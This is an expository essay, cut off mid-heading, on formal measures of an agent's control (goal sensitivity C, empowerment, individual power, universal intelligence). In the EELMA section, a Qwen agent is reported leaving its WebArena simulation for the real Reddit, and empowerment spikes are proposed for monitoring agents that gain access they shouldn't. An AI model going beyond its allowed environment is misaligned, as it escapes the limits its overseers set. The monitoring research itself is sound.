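A drinks machine serves tea or coffee and never gets an order wrong. If tea and coffee are the only goals, its average success is 1 and its C is 0.5. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because its two actions lead with certainty to two different results. If the tester adds soup and juice to the goals, which the machine doesn't stock, half of all orders fail and C drops to 0.25.

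C also drops to 0.25 if the tester considers only tea and coffee but records the colour of the cup, which is red or blue at random. There are then four goals, such as "tea in a red cup", and the machine achieves each of them half the time. Empowerment stays at 1 bit in both cases.

| Goals on the list | Average success | C | 1 + N × C | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 bit |
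| Tea, coffee, soup, juice | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Tea or coffee, in a red or blue cup at random | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Tea or coffee, in a cup whose colour the machine controls | 1 | 0.75 | 4 | 2 bits |

Whether C ought to fall depends on what the score is for. If customers do order soup, the owner of a machine that never serves it would want a score that reflects this failure. Empowerment is more useful to a designer who doesn't yet know what anyone will order and wants to know how many different results the machine can bring about. The fall caused by the cups is harder to defend, because the machine is no worse than before unless somebody cares about the colour.

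Neither change affects the quantity 1 + N × C, though it rises when the machine gains control of the colour. The share of available control, C/C*, also stays the same, because C* falls along with C. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that, under one of the axioms behind individual power, adding goals that nobody can reach must leave it unchanged. But with the exponent of 2 that Heitzig and Potham prefer, replacing the two drinks with the four combinations of drink and random colour lowers individual power from 1 bit to zero.

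A short list of goals can hide differences between agents. On the four platforms, the agent that had learned only two actions had a C of 0.15, and the agent that used all four had 0.45. If the tester asks only for platforms 1 and 2, both agents succeed 70 per cent of the time and reach the other listed platform 10 per cent of the time, so each has a C of 0.30. A developer can therefore double the first agent's score, from 0.15 to 0.30, by leaving out the goals it fails at.

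### Common goals and partial goals

One fix is to weight each goal by how often people want it. Suppose tea and coffee each make up 45 per cent of orders, and soup and juice 5 per cent each. If the machine serves tea to customers who order soup and coffee to those who order juice, its C is 0.45, close to the 0.5 it had on the short list. The weights also change the highest possible score. A machine that could serve all four drinks would have a C of 0.59 with these weights and 0.75 with equal ones, so testers can't directly compare scores that use different weights.

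Modirshanechi and colleagues check which of their results still hold when goals are weighted unevenly. The three criteria for reaching a goal still conflict, because the conflict concerns each goal separately. The guarantee for opportunity windows becomes weaker. With four equally common goals, average success is at least 4/3 times C, but if the rarest goal comes up once in twenty trials, the lower bound is only about 1.05 times C.

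The upper limit on goal information needs a stricter form of consistency. Suppose the tester names platform 1 in 70 per cent of trials and each of the others in 10 per cent, and the agent's jumps land as intended 70 per cent of the time. The agent then lands on platform 2 intentionally in 7 per cent of trials, and lands there after aiming at platform 1 in another 7 per cent. If the tester named platform 1 any more often, an observer who saw the agent on platform 2 should guess that its goal was platform 1. To rule this out, Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the agent's chance of reaching a rare goal when it aims there with its chance of landing there when it aims for a common goal. The ratio of the first chance to the second must be at least the ratio of the common goal's frequency to the rare goal's. Picking the best available skill for each goal guarantees ordinary consistency but not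 the stricter form.

Letting a goal specify only part of the state, such as the drink without the colour, solves the problem of the cups by bringing C back to 0.5. Weights don't solve it, since all four combinations may be equally common. Modirshanechi and colleagues leave the general theory of partial goals to future work. But for exact timing, their proof that success equals C plus 1/N still holds if every state satisfies exactly one goal. It fails if goals overlap, as "tea" and "a hot drink" do, because one outcome can then count as two successes.

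Deciding which details to ignore is harder when the state is text. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), a language model suggests the next piece of a program that a person is writing, and the state is the program's text. Under that definition, renaming a variable produces a new state even though the program still does the same thing.

### Where the test starts and how long it lasts

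C and C* also belong to a particular starting state and time limit. On a five-by-five grid, suppose an agent can move to a neighbouring cell or wait, and the tester scores its position after exactly K steps:

| Starting cell | C* for K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Corner | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.96 |

A short step limit makes the score depend heavily on where the agent starts, while a long one makes it unable to distinguish fast agents from slow ones. An agent that takes twice as many steps as an efficient one can still get from the centre to any cell in eight steps, so its C is 0.96. In four steps it can reach only 13 of the 25 cells, and its C is half of C*.

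To get a single score, the tester has to average over starting states, and the result depends on which states are chosen. Weighting all states equally measures how well the agent can control its future from wherever it is placed. Using the states the agent reaches through its own actions also rewards it for avoiding dead ends. A user may want that, but the score then combines the agent's skill at reaching good states with its skill at controlling what happens from a given state.

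### Goals on a continuous track

In a continuous space, an agent has practically no chance of stopping at an exact point, so the tester has to decide how close counts as reaching the goal. Suppose an agent on a ten-metre track is equally likely to stop anywhere within half a metre of its target. The tester divides the track into equal segments and treats each as a goal.

| Segments | Length of each | C | 1 + N × C |
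|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 m | 0.80 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 m | 0.90 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 cm | 0.09 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 cm | 0.009 | 10 |

As the segments get shorter, C shrinks towards zero, but 1 + N × C approaches 10, the number of targets the agent can aim for without risk of confusing them. The agent's empowerment is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If the agent never missed, this number of targets would grow without limit as the number of segments increased.

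The tolerance can also change which agent ranks higher. Suppose a second agent stops exactly on its target 60 per cent of the time and otherwise doesn't move. With one-metre segments, the first agent always succeeds and the second succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. With half-metre segments, the first agent's success rate falls to 50 per cent, and the second ranks higher. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove their results only for finite spaces. They expect the link between control and goal-reaching to extend to continuous spaces under suitable assumptions, but think the link between control and skill learning may need stronger assumptions.

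### Estimating C from runs

Once the tester has made these choices, C is fairly easy to estimate from the table of results. With exact timing and 100 runs for each of the four platforms, the four-action agent's average success of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.02, and its C has about the same standard error.

A large environment doesn't necessarily need more runs. If there are a million goals, the tester can draw 400 at random and run the agent once for each. The average success is as precise as before, and subtracting one millionth from it gives C. Under an opportunity window, the tester can average each run's contribution to C. But with one run per goal, most of the table stays empty, so the tester can't check whether the policy is consistent.

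### Estimates from interaction logs

When people already use a system, the tester may have only a log of what they tried to do and what happened. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a lower limit on goal information from two statistics of such a log. *Efficacy*, P, is the share of sessions in which the person achieved the goal she was pursuing. *Specificity*, K̄, is the average number of goals on the list that a session satisfied, whether or not she intended them. With N goals, K̄/N is the probability that a session satisfies a goal picked at random. They prove that

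goal information ≥ P log₂ [P / (K̄/N)] + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (1 − K̄/N)]

They call the right-hand side the *satisfaction floor*. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads as often as people achieve their goals and another that does so as often as those goals would be achieved by chance. Unlike their earlier floor, it allows goals to overlap.

P is the mean of the diagonal of the table of results and K̄/N is the mean of the whole table, so P − K̄/N is C for an opportunity window without discounting. Suppose a service offers ten tasks, and people complete the one they want in 80 per cent of sessions and complete an average of 1.5 of the ten per session. C is then 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65, and the floor is 1.51 bits out of a possible 3.32.

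The satisfaction floor is never lower than Modirshanechi and colleagues' lower bound of 2C² nats for opportunity windows, and it can be considerably higher. In the earlier example with a direct route to g₂, their bound is 1.52 bits, the satisfaction floor is 1.79 bits, and the actual goal information is 1.88 bits.

Like goal information, a positive floor doesn't show that people get what they want. If a service with four tasks always completes exactly one of them but never the one the person chose, the floor is still 0.42 bits. C is −0.25 in this case, and its negative sign indicates the problem.

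Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using the floor to monitor whether people are gradually losing power to the AI systems they use. They warn against rewarding a system for a high floor, because that would corrupt the measurement. The log also has to record which goal each person was pursuing and correctly label which goals each session satisfied.

The theorem assumes that all goals are equally common and that the sessions begin in the same state. But people often choose their goals because of the situation they are in. If passengers ask for the station only when they are already on the bus to it, the efficacy calculated from a log will be high whether or not their requests have any effect. Only a tester who assigns goals at random can rule this out.

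### Why C* is harder to find

Measuring C requires running one policy, whereas measuring C* requires searching over all policies. In a deterministic environment with exact timing, counting reachable states is enough. If outcomes depend on chance, the tester has to solve a separate planning problem for each goal. An opportunity window makes the planning much harder because the planner has to track which places the agent has already visited, and 20 places allow about a million combinations of visited places.

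If the tester doesn't know the transition probabilities, estimating them tends to overestimate C*, whereas an incomplete search can only underestimate it. Suppose a strong wind scatters every jump evenly over the four platforms, so C* is zero. The tester tries each action ten times and, for each platform, notes the highest success rate that any action achieved. Some action will usually have been lucky, so the highest rate averages 0.39 instead of 0.25, and the formula for C* gives about 0.14 on average instead of zero. To avoid this error, the tester can use one set of runs to choose the best action for each platform and a fresh set to score it.

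### Picking the true future out of a line-up

Mutual information is even harder to estimate in large environments, because it depends on the whole distribution of outcomes. *Contrastive estimation* replaces the calculation with the kind of guessing game that contrastive RL uses. A neural network gives a score f to the state that followed an action and to others from unrelated runs, and training raises the score of the true future relative to the rest. With L candidates in all, the estimate in bits is the average of

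log₂ [e^f(true future) / (the mean of e^f over all L candidates)]

If actions have no effect on the future, the network can't tell the candidates apart, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate is zero. The more the action determines what follows, the better the network can tell them apart. With enough games, the average is a lower bound on the mutual information.

The estimate also can't exceed log₂ L, because the true future is one of the L candidates and so the mean can't be less than 1/L of the numerator. With 64 candidates, the limit is 6 bits. The person in the hall with seven working switches had 9 bits of empowerment, and measuring that would require at least 512 candidates. Measuring 20 bits would require about a million.

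Estimates are too low even when they are well below the ceiling. If an agent picks at random from four routes that lead with certainty to different places, the true value is 2 bits. Even a perfect network gives an estimate of only 0.75 bits with two candidates and 1.32 with four, because the other candidates are sometimes the same place as the true future. With 64 candidates, the estimate is 1.96 bits.

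### Empowerment of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a command to a web browser, and also observes its environment as text. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked whether empowerment could help evaluate such agents where nobody has written tasks or rewards. They measured effective empowerment, taken here as how much information an agent's current action carries about its state at a random later time, averaged over the situations the agent encountered.

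EELMA trains one network to recognise the future from the agent's current observation and another to recognise it from the observation and action together. The difference between the two scores estimates what the action adds. Each network maximises a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds isn't a bound, so the result can be too high, too low or even negative.

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on text versions of a five-by-five grid and of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between rods. Both are small enough that the right answer can be calculated, and EELMA's estimates ranked states in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. The researchers then reworded the observations, so that "agent is located at x=2,y=1" might become "agent stands at x,y=2,1". A method that counts each wording as a separate state had a typical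 error of 0.30 bits on the grid, compared with 0.05 for EELMA, which represents similar sentences by similar numbers.

In these games, agents with higher empowerment tended to earn more reward. Removing the instruction to reason step by step cut empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on a four-by-four grid. Letting the agent remember its last three steps raised empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits.

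The results were less clear on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. Song and colleagues compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four sites. On three of the sites, they report rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between empowerment and discounted reward, which favours agents that finish quickly. Over all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, but simpler measures of the variety in an agent's behaviour reached 0.16 at most.

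The relation also depends on the criterion of success. These are the figures for three of the models on WebArena's copy of Reddit, a discussion site:

| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Estimated empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | **0.054** | **0.71 bits** |
| o3 | **17.1%** | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |

Of the three models, GPT-4o has the highest empowerment and discounted reward. However, o3 completed the most tasks despite having the lowest empowerment, so a user willing to wait would choose o3.

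Some agents had influence that didn't help them with the task. Qwen performed poorly on the Reddit tasks but had fairly high empowerment, because in 40 per cent of its runs it left the simulation for outside websites, including the real Reddit. On the shopping site, empowerment and reward were unrelated. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents could navigate the site well enough but had trouble reasoning about prices.

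Empowerment also failed as a measure of competence on part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which agents use software tools. Across three sizes of Qwen2.5, larger models had higher empowerment and higher reward on airline tasks. On retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3 to 7 per cent of the time, smaller models had higher empowerment. They made varied invalid tool calls and got varied error messages back, so their actions carried a lot of information about what they would see next.

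EELMA's calculation uses no goals or rewards, but the score can still depend on which goals the tester gives the agent. An agent that always did the same thing in the same situation would have zero effective empowerment, however capable it was. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals to vary their behaviour, and added goals written by a language model when WebArena had too few.

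Empowerment may be more useful for spotting important moments within a run than for ranking agents. In one experiment, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could manage an online shop. GPT-4o with a one-step memory did log in during 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. Song and colleagues propose using such jumps to detect when an agent gains access to something it shouldn't have, without listing every such action in advance. True empowerment can't be negative, so the −0.09 is estimation error, and it is a third the size of the 0.27-bit signal a monitor would look for.

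## Do people judge their own control in this way?

People often have to judge how much control a situation would give them, for example when choosing a job or a place to live. *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control* (Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz, 2025) proposes that people feel in control when they are ready to collect rewards that nobody has announced yet. On this view, a visitor waiting for a message that will tell her where to go would feel more in control at a crossroads than at the end of a pier.

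The formal version assumes that the person knows, or thinks she knows, what each action does, and that no outcome matters to her in advance. She must decide which state is best to wait in before somebody announces a randomly drawn goal state, which she then has one action to reach.

Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that where she should wait depends on what she wants to maximise. If she wants the highest expected reward, she should wait where she has the most distinct actions. If she wants the best chance of a guaranteed reward, she should wait where she can reach the most states with certainty. If she only wants a chance of some reward, she should wait where there are the most states she could possibly reach.

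*Degree-ℓ empowerment*, written Empℓ, covers all three cases. The calculation starts with the *reachability* of each state, r(s′), which is the highest probability with which any one action leads there. The parameter ℓ then adjusts the reachabilities, and the last step combines them across all states. A simple formula with these properties is

score = Σ r(s′)^ℓ

When ℓ is close to 0, every state the person might reach counts almost fully. When ℓ is very large, only states she is certain to reach count. When ℓ = 1, the score is 1 + N C*, which is the number of effectively distinct actions in the one-step result of Modirshanechi and colleagues.

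We can apply the formula to the earlier choice between two routes that always work and four that work 70 per cent of the time:

| ℓ | Two certain routes | Four unreliable routes |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2 | **4** |
| 0.5 | 2 | **3.35** |
| 1 | 2 | **2.8** |
| 2 | **2** | 1.96 |
| Very large | **2** | 0 |

The ranking changes when ℓ is about 1.94, as it did for individual power. The two formulas have the same form, apart from a logarithm, with ℓ in place of Heitzig and Potham's exponent ζ.

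According to Modirshanechi and colleagues, earlier measures of control each capture only one of the three notions. Klyubin's empowerment is closest to counting the states a person can reach with certainty. Huys and Dayan's 2009 measure is the highest entropy a person's outcomes could have, which is closer to counting possible outcomes. On the platforms where a strong wind scatters every jump, that entropy is 2 bits, while empowerment and C* are both zero.

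### Choosing a room for gold

To test the proposal, Modirshanechi and colleagues had 71 people play a game set in twelve virtual rooms, each a three-by-three grid. The rooms differed in how many actions they offered and how predictable the actions were. A gold coin was equally likely to appear in any of the outer cells. On each of 132 trials, participants chose which of two rooms they would rather be in when the coin appeared. They knew the experimenter would then pick the best action available in that room.

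The choices therefore concerned objective controllability, and participants' own skill at picking actions played no part.

Such choices can reveal ℓ. Suppose one room has two actions, each certain to lead to a different outer cell. Another room also has two actions, but each leads to one of two cells with equal probability, so four cells are within reach. The chance of collecting the coin is one in four in both rooms, so a person with ℓ = 1 has no preference. With ℓ = 2, the first room scores 2 and the second scores 1. With ℓ = 0.5, the first room still scores 2, but the second scores 2.83.

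Empℓ best explained the choices of 50 participants, with a normalised accuracy above 80 per cent. Another 17 seemed simply to count the actions in each room, whether or not those actions had different effects. A model with a separate, freely fitted value for each room best explained the choices of the remaining four.

Of the 50 people, 32 had an ℓ below 1, so they favoured possible rewards, and 18 had an ℓ above 1, so they favoured certain ones. Nobody had an ℓ of exactly 1, although the researchers had checked that their method could detect it. So none of the 50 ranked rooms by C*, even though doing so would have brought them the most gold on average. For instance, someone with ℓ = 0.5 would prefer a room with four cells that she can each reach 40 per cent of the time to a room with two cells she can always reach. That choice would lower her chance of getting the coin from 25 to 20 per cent.

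The majority's preference also conflicts with Heitzig and Potham's reliability axiom, which rules out exponents of 1 or less. An assistant that used the exponent Heitzig and Potham prefer, 2, would value reliability more than most of these participants did.

Participants also filled in questionnaires about their tolerance of uncertainty and their *locus of control*, how far they think their own actions, rather than chance or other people, determine what happens to them. One of four patterns in the answers predicted log ℓ, with a correlation of 0.45 (p = 0.002). People who reported more internal control tended to have a lower ℓ. Multiplying the p-value by four to allow for the four patterns still gives only 0.008. However, the pattern accounted for just 11 per cent of the variation in answers, and the researchers say they need more data to interpret it.

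A fuller preprint by the same three researchers, *An integrative framework for the human sense of control*, reports that the measure predicted preferences in two experiments, one about seeking rewards and the other about avoiding punishments. Including avoidance is useful because it can reverse which situation is better. The four unreliable routes give a person a better chance of reaching a platform that someone else chooses. But if someone names a platform to avoid, she still lands on it 10 per cent of the time with those routes, whereas with the two certain routes she can always avoid it.

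### What the choices leave open

The gold game recorded which rooms people preferred, but not how much control they felt they had. A person with ℓ = 0.5 gives a 25 per cent chance half the weight of a certainty. She may do this because she values having a possibility open or because she overestimates small chances, and she would choose the same rooms either way.

The formula above also gives a strange result when ℓ is low. Each windy platform has a reachability of 0.25, so the score for ℓ = 0.5 is 4 × 0.5 = 2. That equals the score for two perfectly reliable routes, even though the person's choice of action makes no difference in the wind. If people do rank such places equally, it's doubtful that they prefer control, and they may just like having many ways to get lucky.

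People may also choose flexible situations only because they plan for rewards that may change, and not because they value control for itself. Liljeholm (2022), in *Flexible control as surrogate reward or dynamic reward maximization*, tested this with 120 people recruited online. Each made 48 choices between two rooms of a casino. Each room had two slot machines that produced red, green or blue tokens with known probabilities, and participants learned each colour's value only after choosing a room. In some rooms they could pick a machine on every play, while in others a computer alternated between the two.

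Liljeholm compared three models of these choices. All three included learning from past winnings and a bonus for being free to choose. The second added a bonus for the information-theoretic distance between the machines, which equals the mutual information between machine and colour when the player uses both equally often. The third instead averaged the better machine's payoff over all combinations of possible token values from −$3 to $3.

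The second and third models can disagree. Suppose one machine in a room gives red or green with equal probability, and the other gives red or blue, also with equal probability. In a second room, one machine gives green 89 per cent of the time and blue otherwise, and the other gives blue 89 per cent of the time and green otherwise. The distance is half a bit in both rooms, so the rooms are equal under the second model. But the average payoff from the better machine is about $0.57 a play in the first room and $0.89 in the second.

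The planning model fitted people's choices best and also earned the most money in simulations. Its average over possible values is the same kind of quantity as adaptation in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, so people's preferences here followed expected usefulness more closely than information. This doesn't contradict the gold game, where people departed from expected reward in both directions, because none of Liljeholm's three models had a parameter for preferring certainty or possibility. However, the gold game can't separate planning from a liking for control. The experimenter picked the action in every room, so free and forced play couldn't be compared as they were in the casino.

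Asking people how much control they feel measures the feeling more directly. In *Sense of control buffers against stress*, 674 people completed a computer task and rated how much control they felt. A model based on the task's settings predicted these ratings, with median correlations of 0.54 and 0.69 in the two studies. In a subsample of 295 people, those whose sense of control the researchers had strengthened were less affected by later stress than a neutral comparison group. The paper defines control only in terms of actions that help to bring about good outcomes or avoid bad ones, whereas C counts every state as a goal, including states that nobody wants.

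### Learning whether actions matter

Both room games showed participants the relevant probabilities, but in ordinary life people have to work out for themselves whether their actions make a difference. According to one family of theories, including Huys and Dayan's, people learn how outcomes depend on their actions and then apply their conclusions to new situations. This could explain *learned helplessness*, in which people or animals exposed to uncontrollable stress later stay passive even when they could act.

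Ligneul (2021) proposed measuring controllability by *transfer entropy*, which is how much knowing the action improves a prediction of the next state made from the current state. The maximum transfer entropy is Klyubin's empowerment, which was 0.64 bits on the platforms with 70 per cent reliability.

An agent that always aims at platform 1 has a transfer entropy of zero, because its action never varies and therefore adds nothing to the prediction. It can't tell from its own experience whether the other actions would have led somewhere else. Similarly, someone who has stopped trying gets no evidence that trying would help.

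Describing a later study by Ligneul and colleagues, the Champalimaud Foundation (2022) notes that high levels of stress, anxiety and depression often lead people to believe that their actions don't matter when they do.

People can also mistake success for control. Teodorescu and Erev (2014) found that frequent rewards did more to prevent helpless behaviour than a real link between actions and outcomes. If that holds generally, the visitor on the circular bus line, who reaches every stop whatever her message says, might not feel helpless even though her C is zero.

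Control may also depend on what a person is willing to spend. *The resource elasticity of control* (Solomyak, Emanuel and Eldar, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments in which 514 people had to infer how much an outcome depended on the resources they invested, such as money. A traveller may have little control over when she arrives if she can afford only the bus, but much more if she can pay for a taxi. A single value of C* does not show this difference unless the tester fixes her budget or includes it in the state.

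### Several kinds of competence

A sense of control is only part of what psychologists mean by competence. *Self-determination theory*, an influential account of human motivation, treats competence as a basic need. Deterding and colleagues (2024) analysed texts on the theory from 1985 to 2023 and found four different meanings of the term. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, matched these meanings to reward functions from reinforcement learning, arguing that a formula exposes assumptions that a verbal theory can leave hidden. We can make a similar match with measures of control:

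| Kind of competence | What the person notices | Closest measure of control |
|---|---|---|
| Effectance | Her action has consequences, intended or not | None |
| Skill use | She can use a skill, or is using one | Potential or effective empowerment |
| Task performance | She does well at a task she intended to do | Goal sensitivity |
| Capacity growth | Her skills are getting stronger or more varied | Change in goal sensitivity over time |

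Lintunen and colleagues model effectance with RIDE, a method that rewards an agent for the change it causes between one observation and the next. RIDE divides this reward by the square root of the number of visits to the new state, so the same change brings half as much reward on the fourth visit as on the first. This fits the original 1959 definition of effectance, which required novelty, better than it fits recent versions of the theory, which don't.

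A child who knocks over a tower by accident experiences effectance, but the accident doesn't increase her goal sensitivity. It may not increase her empowerment either, because a single action with a single effect, however dramatic, provides zero bits of empowerment. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) uses a similar distinction to study how people explore. A dimmer is more empowering than a light switch because it gives reliable control over more levels of brightness. The researchers compared control alone, variety alone and the two together, and concluded that children and adults are sensitive to both control and variety.

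Lintunen and colleagues model skill use with two of the skill-learning methods described earlier, *Variational Intrinsic Control* and *Diversity Is All You Need*. The first learns which skills are most empowering in each situation, so it models noticing an opportunity. The second rewards an agent when its current skill is easy to recognise, so it models noticing that a skill is in use. Brändle and colleagues (2023) applied a related idea to human exploration, describing empowerment as choosing options that open up as many further options as possible.

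Task performance is the meaning closest to goal sensitivity. Lintunen and colleagues represent it with a system called RIG, in which an agent sets itself a goal and earns more reward the closer it gets. The bus passenger would also earn a high reward if her goal happened to be the station. Goal sensitivity excludes this kind of success, but it leaves out another part of the psychological idea, that the task should demand a certain level of skill. An easy task and a hard one can give the same score, as with the well-signposted town.

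To represent difficulty, Lintunen and colleagues use CURIOUS, a system that steers an agent towards goals at which its success rate is rising or falling. It stops steering the agent towards goals that the agent already reaches every time. People may also lose interest in goals they always reach. If a player gets bored with a game she has mastered, her current level of control can't explain why, because she has as much control as ever. She may be bored because her skills have stopped growing. Lintunen and colleagues call for experiments with people and machines to find out which of these formulas describe human motivation.

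## How does the measure compare with other formal accounts of agency?

A tester measures goal sensitivity by changing the agent's goal while keeping the environment the same. Other formal accounts of agency vary the environment, fix a single goal or score only the outcome, so an agent can score very well under one account and badly under another. The table compares five of them with goal sensitivity.

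| Account | What it averages over | What it holds fixed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal sensitivity | Goals | One environment | How hard the control was to achieve |
| Universal intelligence | Environments, with simple ones counting more | A reference computer | Whether the agent can follow an instruction |
| Optimisation power | Nothing, since it scores one outcome | An order of preference | Luck |
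| Bounded goal-conditioned agent | Nothing, since the worst goal decides | One environment and a limit on how complex goals can be | How much control the environment allows |
| Maximum-entropy goal-directedness | The agent's decisions | A utility function, or a family of them | How much the decisions matter |
| Telic controllability | Nothing, since the answer is yes or no | A default policy and a limit on changing it | How the agent responds to a goal it receives |

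### Reward in many environments

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed *universal intelligence*, which measures how well an agent does across all the environments that a computer program could produce. The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over environments μ, each with its own rewards. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, scaled to be at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment on a chosen *reference machine*. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that needs 13 bits counts an eighth as much as one that needs 10.

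In the universal intelligence account, nobody tells the agent its goal. Suppose the four platforms are four equally weighted environments that differ only in which platform gives a reward. With a single move, the agent can't know where to aim, so every agent averages 0.25. With many moves, an agent that remembers which platform gave the reward will soon do better than one that doesn't. An agent's universal intelligence therefore depends on how well it discovers what brings reward, while goal sensitivity measures what an agent does when it already has its goal.

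Universal intelligence also includes reward that the agent would have received anyway. An environment that gives a reward of 1 whatever the agent does adds the same amount to every agent's score. This doesn't change how the agents rank, but a positive score is therefore not evidence of control.

The ranking of agents can change with the reference machine. Suppose there are only two environments, one that rewards pressing a left button and one that rewards pressing a right button. If their shortest programs are 3 and 6 bits long, an agent that always presses left scores 1/8 and one that always presses right scores 1/64. A machine that swaps the two lengths reverses the ranking. One general-purpose machine can imitate another by running a translation program, so the length of the translator limits how much the shortest program for an environment can differ in length between the two machines.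 But even a 10-bit translator allows an environment's weight to differ by a factor of up to 1,024. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy, some choice of machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Goal sensitivity also depends on a choice, because the tester picks the goals and their weights. But the tester can publish the list of goals, and anyone can check whether it suits the purpose. Justifying the choice of reference machine is much harder. No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can calculate an exact universal intelligence score.

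### How rare the outcome was

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *optimisation power*, which measures how small a target an agent has hit. We rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and count those at least as good as the one that happened:

optimisation power = −log₂ (number at least as good / number of all outcomes)

Suppose an agent prefers platform 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4. Landing on platform 1 scores 2 bits, because only one outcome in four is that good. Platform 2 scores 1 bit, and platform 4 scores 0. The agent gets credit for coming close, which none of the three criteria used with goal sensitivity would give it.

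If a tester names one platform and the others are all equally bad, a hit is worth 2 bits and a miss is worth zero. An agent that lands where it aims 70 per cent of the time then averages 1.4 bits. With N equally common goals and exact timing, the average is

(C + 1/N) × log₂ N

so average optimisation power ranks agents in the same order as C does. The two differ in where they put zero. An agent that always aims at platform 1 has a C of zero but averages 0.5 bits, because the tester sometimes happens to name platform 1.

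We can infer even less from a single outcome. If a town has 32 places to visit and the message names the station, the bus passenger scores 5 bits for arriving there, the same as a visitor who found her own way. Yudkowsky also suggested measuring intelligence by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. That would distinguish efficient agents from wasteful ones, but it wouldn't show whether an agent was skilled or lucky.

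### Competence at every goal

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) judge an agent by its performance on its worst goal instead of its average performance. They define a *bounded goal-conditioned agent* by two numbers, a failure rate δ and a maximum goal depth n. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best policy. If δ is 0.2 and the best policy would achieve a goal half the time, the agent must achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time.

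*Depth* is the number of subgoals that the agent has to complete in order. "Reach the kitchen" has depth 1, and "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher" has depth 2. If a goal offers alternatives, its depth is that of the longest one. For example, if a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and then report the fault, its goal has depth 2.

The failure rate resembles the share of available control, C/C*, because both compare the agent with the best policy for its environment. But the two can differ widely, because the failure rate measures the worst case and C is an average. Suppose an agent can reach 99 of 100 states with certainty and never reaches the last, although a better policy could. Its C is 0.98 out of a possible 0.99, but its failure rate is 1. On the platforms where a strong wind scatters every jump, every agent has a C of zero, but its failure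 rate at landing on a named platform is also zero, because no policy does better.

#### Recovering a model from choices

Richens and colleagues prove that a bounded agent's policy determines an approximate *world model*, meaning its environment's transition probabilities. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must also have at least two actions, observe the full state and choose without randomness.

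The proof describes how to question the agent by offering it bets. Suppose we want to find the probability that moving across from A on the slippery floor leads to B. We start the agent in D and offer it two bets, both of which require it to return to A and move across ten times. It wins the first bet if at most k of those moves land in B, and the second if more than k do. It must open with a move across to take the first bet and a vertical move to take the second, so its opening move shows which bet it chose.

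We repeat the question with increasing values of k. When k is 8, the first bet has a 26 per cent chance of success and the second 74 per cent, so an optimal agent opens vertically to take the second. When k is 9, the chances are 65 and 35 per cent, and the agent switches to the first bet. The switch happens at the median number of moves that land in B. Dividing 9 by the number of trials, 10, gives an estimate of 0.9, which is the true probability. If the agent's failure rate is 0.5, its choice is less informative, because it might not switch until k is 10, and the estimate would then be 1.

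Each trial adds two subgoals, and the opening move adds one, so ten trials make a goal of depth 21. For a true probability p, the estimate satisfies

error ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For p = 0.9 and a perfect agent, the limit is 0.095 at depth 21 and 0.03 at depth 201. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. For example, if an agent achieves goals of depth 201 only a tenth as often as the best policy, the limit is again 0.095. When δ is small and n is large, a sharper result applies, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to δ/√n + 1/n.

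Rare events can still be missing from the model. If an accident happens once in a thousand moves, the error limit for a perfect agent at depth 201 is about 0.003, three times the accident's probability. So an agent can meet the definition without its policy carrying any information about the accident.

The theorem shows that someone who could put these questions to the agent could work out the probabilities from its answers, not that the agent uses a model to plan. Richens and colleagues make this distinction, but they still claim more than the older *good regulator theorem* of Conant and Ashby (1970), which people often cite as proof that every good controller must be a model of what it controls. They point out that under the older theorem, even a policy that takes the same action in every state can count as a model.

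#### Short-sighted agents

An agent that cares only about the next state doesn't need a world model. On the platforms, it only has to know which action is best for each goal. It would aim the same way whether its jumps landed as intended 70 or 40 per cent of the time, so an observer couldn't infer the right figure from its policy. Richens and colleagues prove the general result with an environment where all actions have the same effect, so every policy is optimal for immediate goals, whatever the transition probabilities are.

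A perfect C after one move is therefore no evidence that the agent's policy contains a world model. Neither theorem covers the goal of eventually reaching a single state, which has depth 1 but may take many moves. Testers measuring goal sensitivity usually score something much closer to that goal than to a bet on ten trials.

#### The experiment

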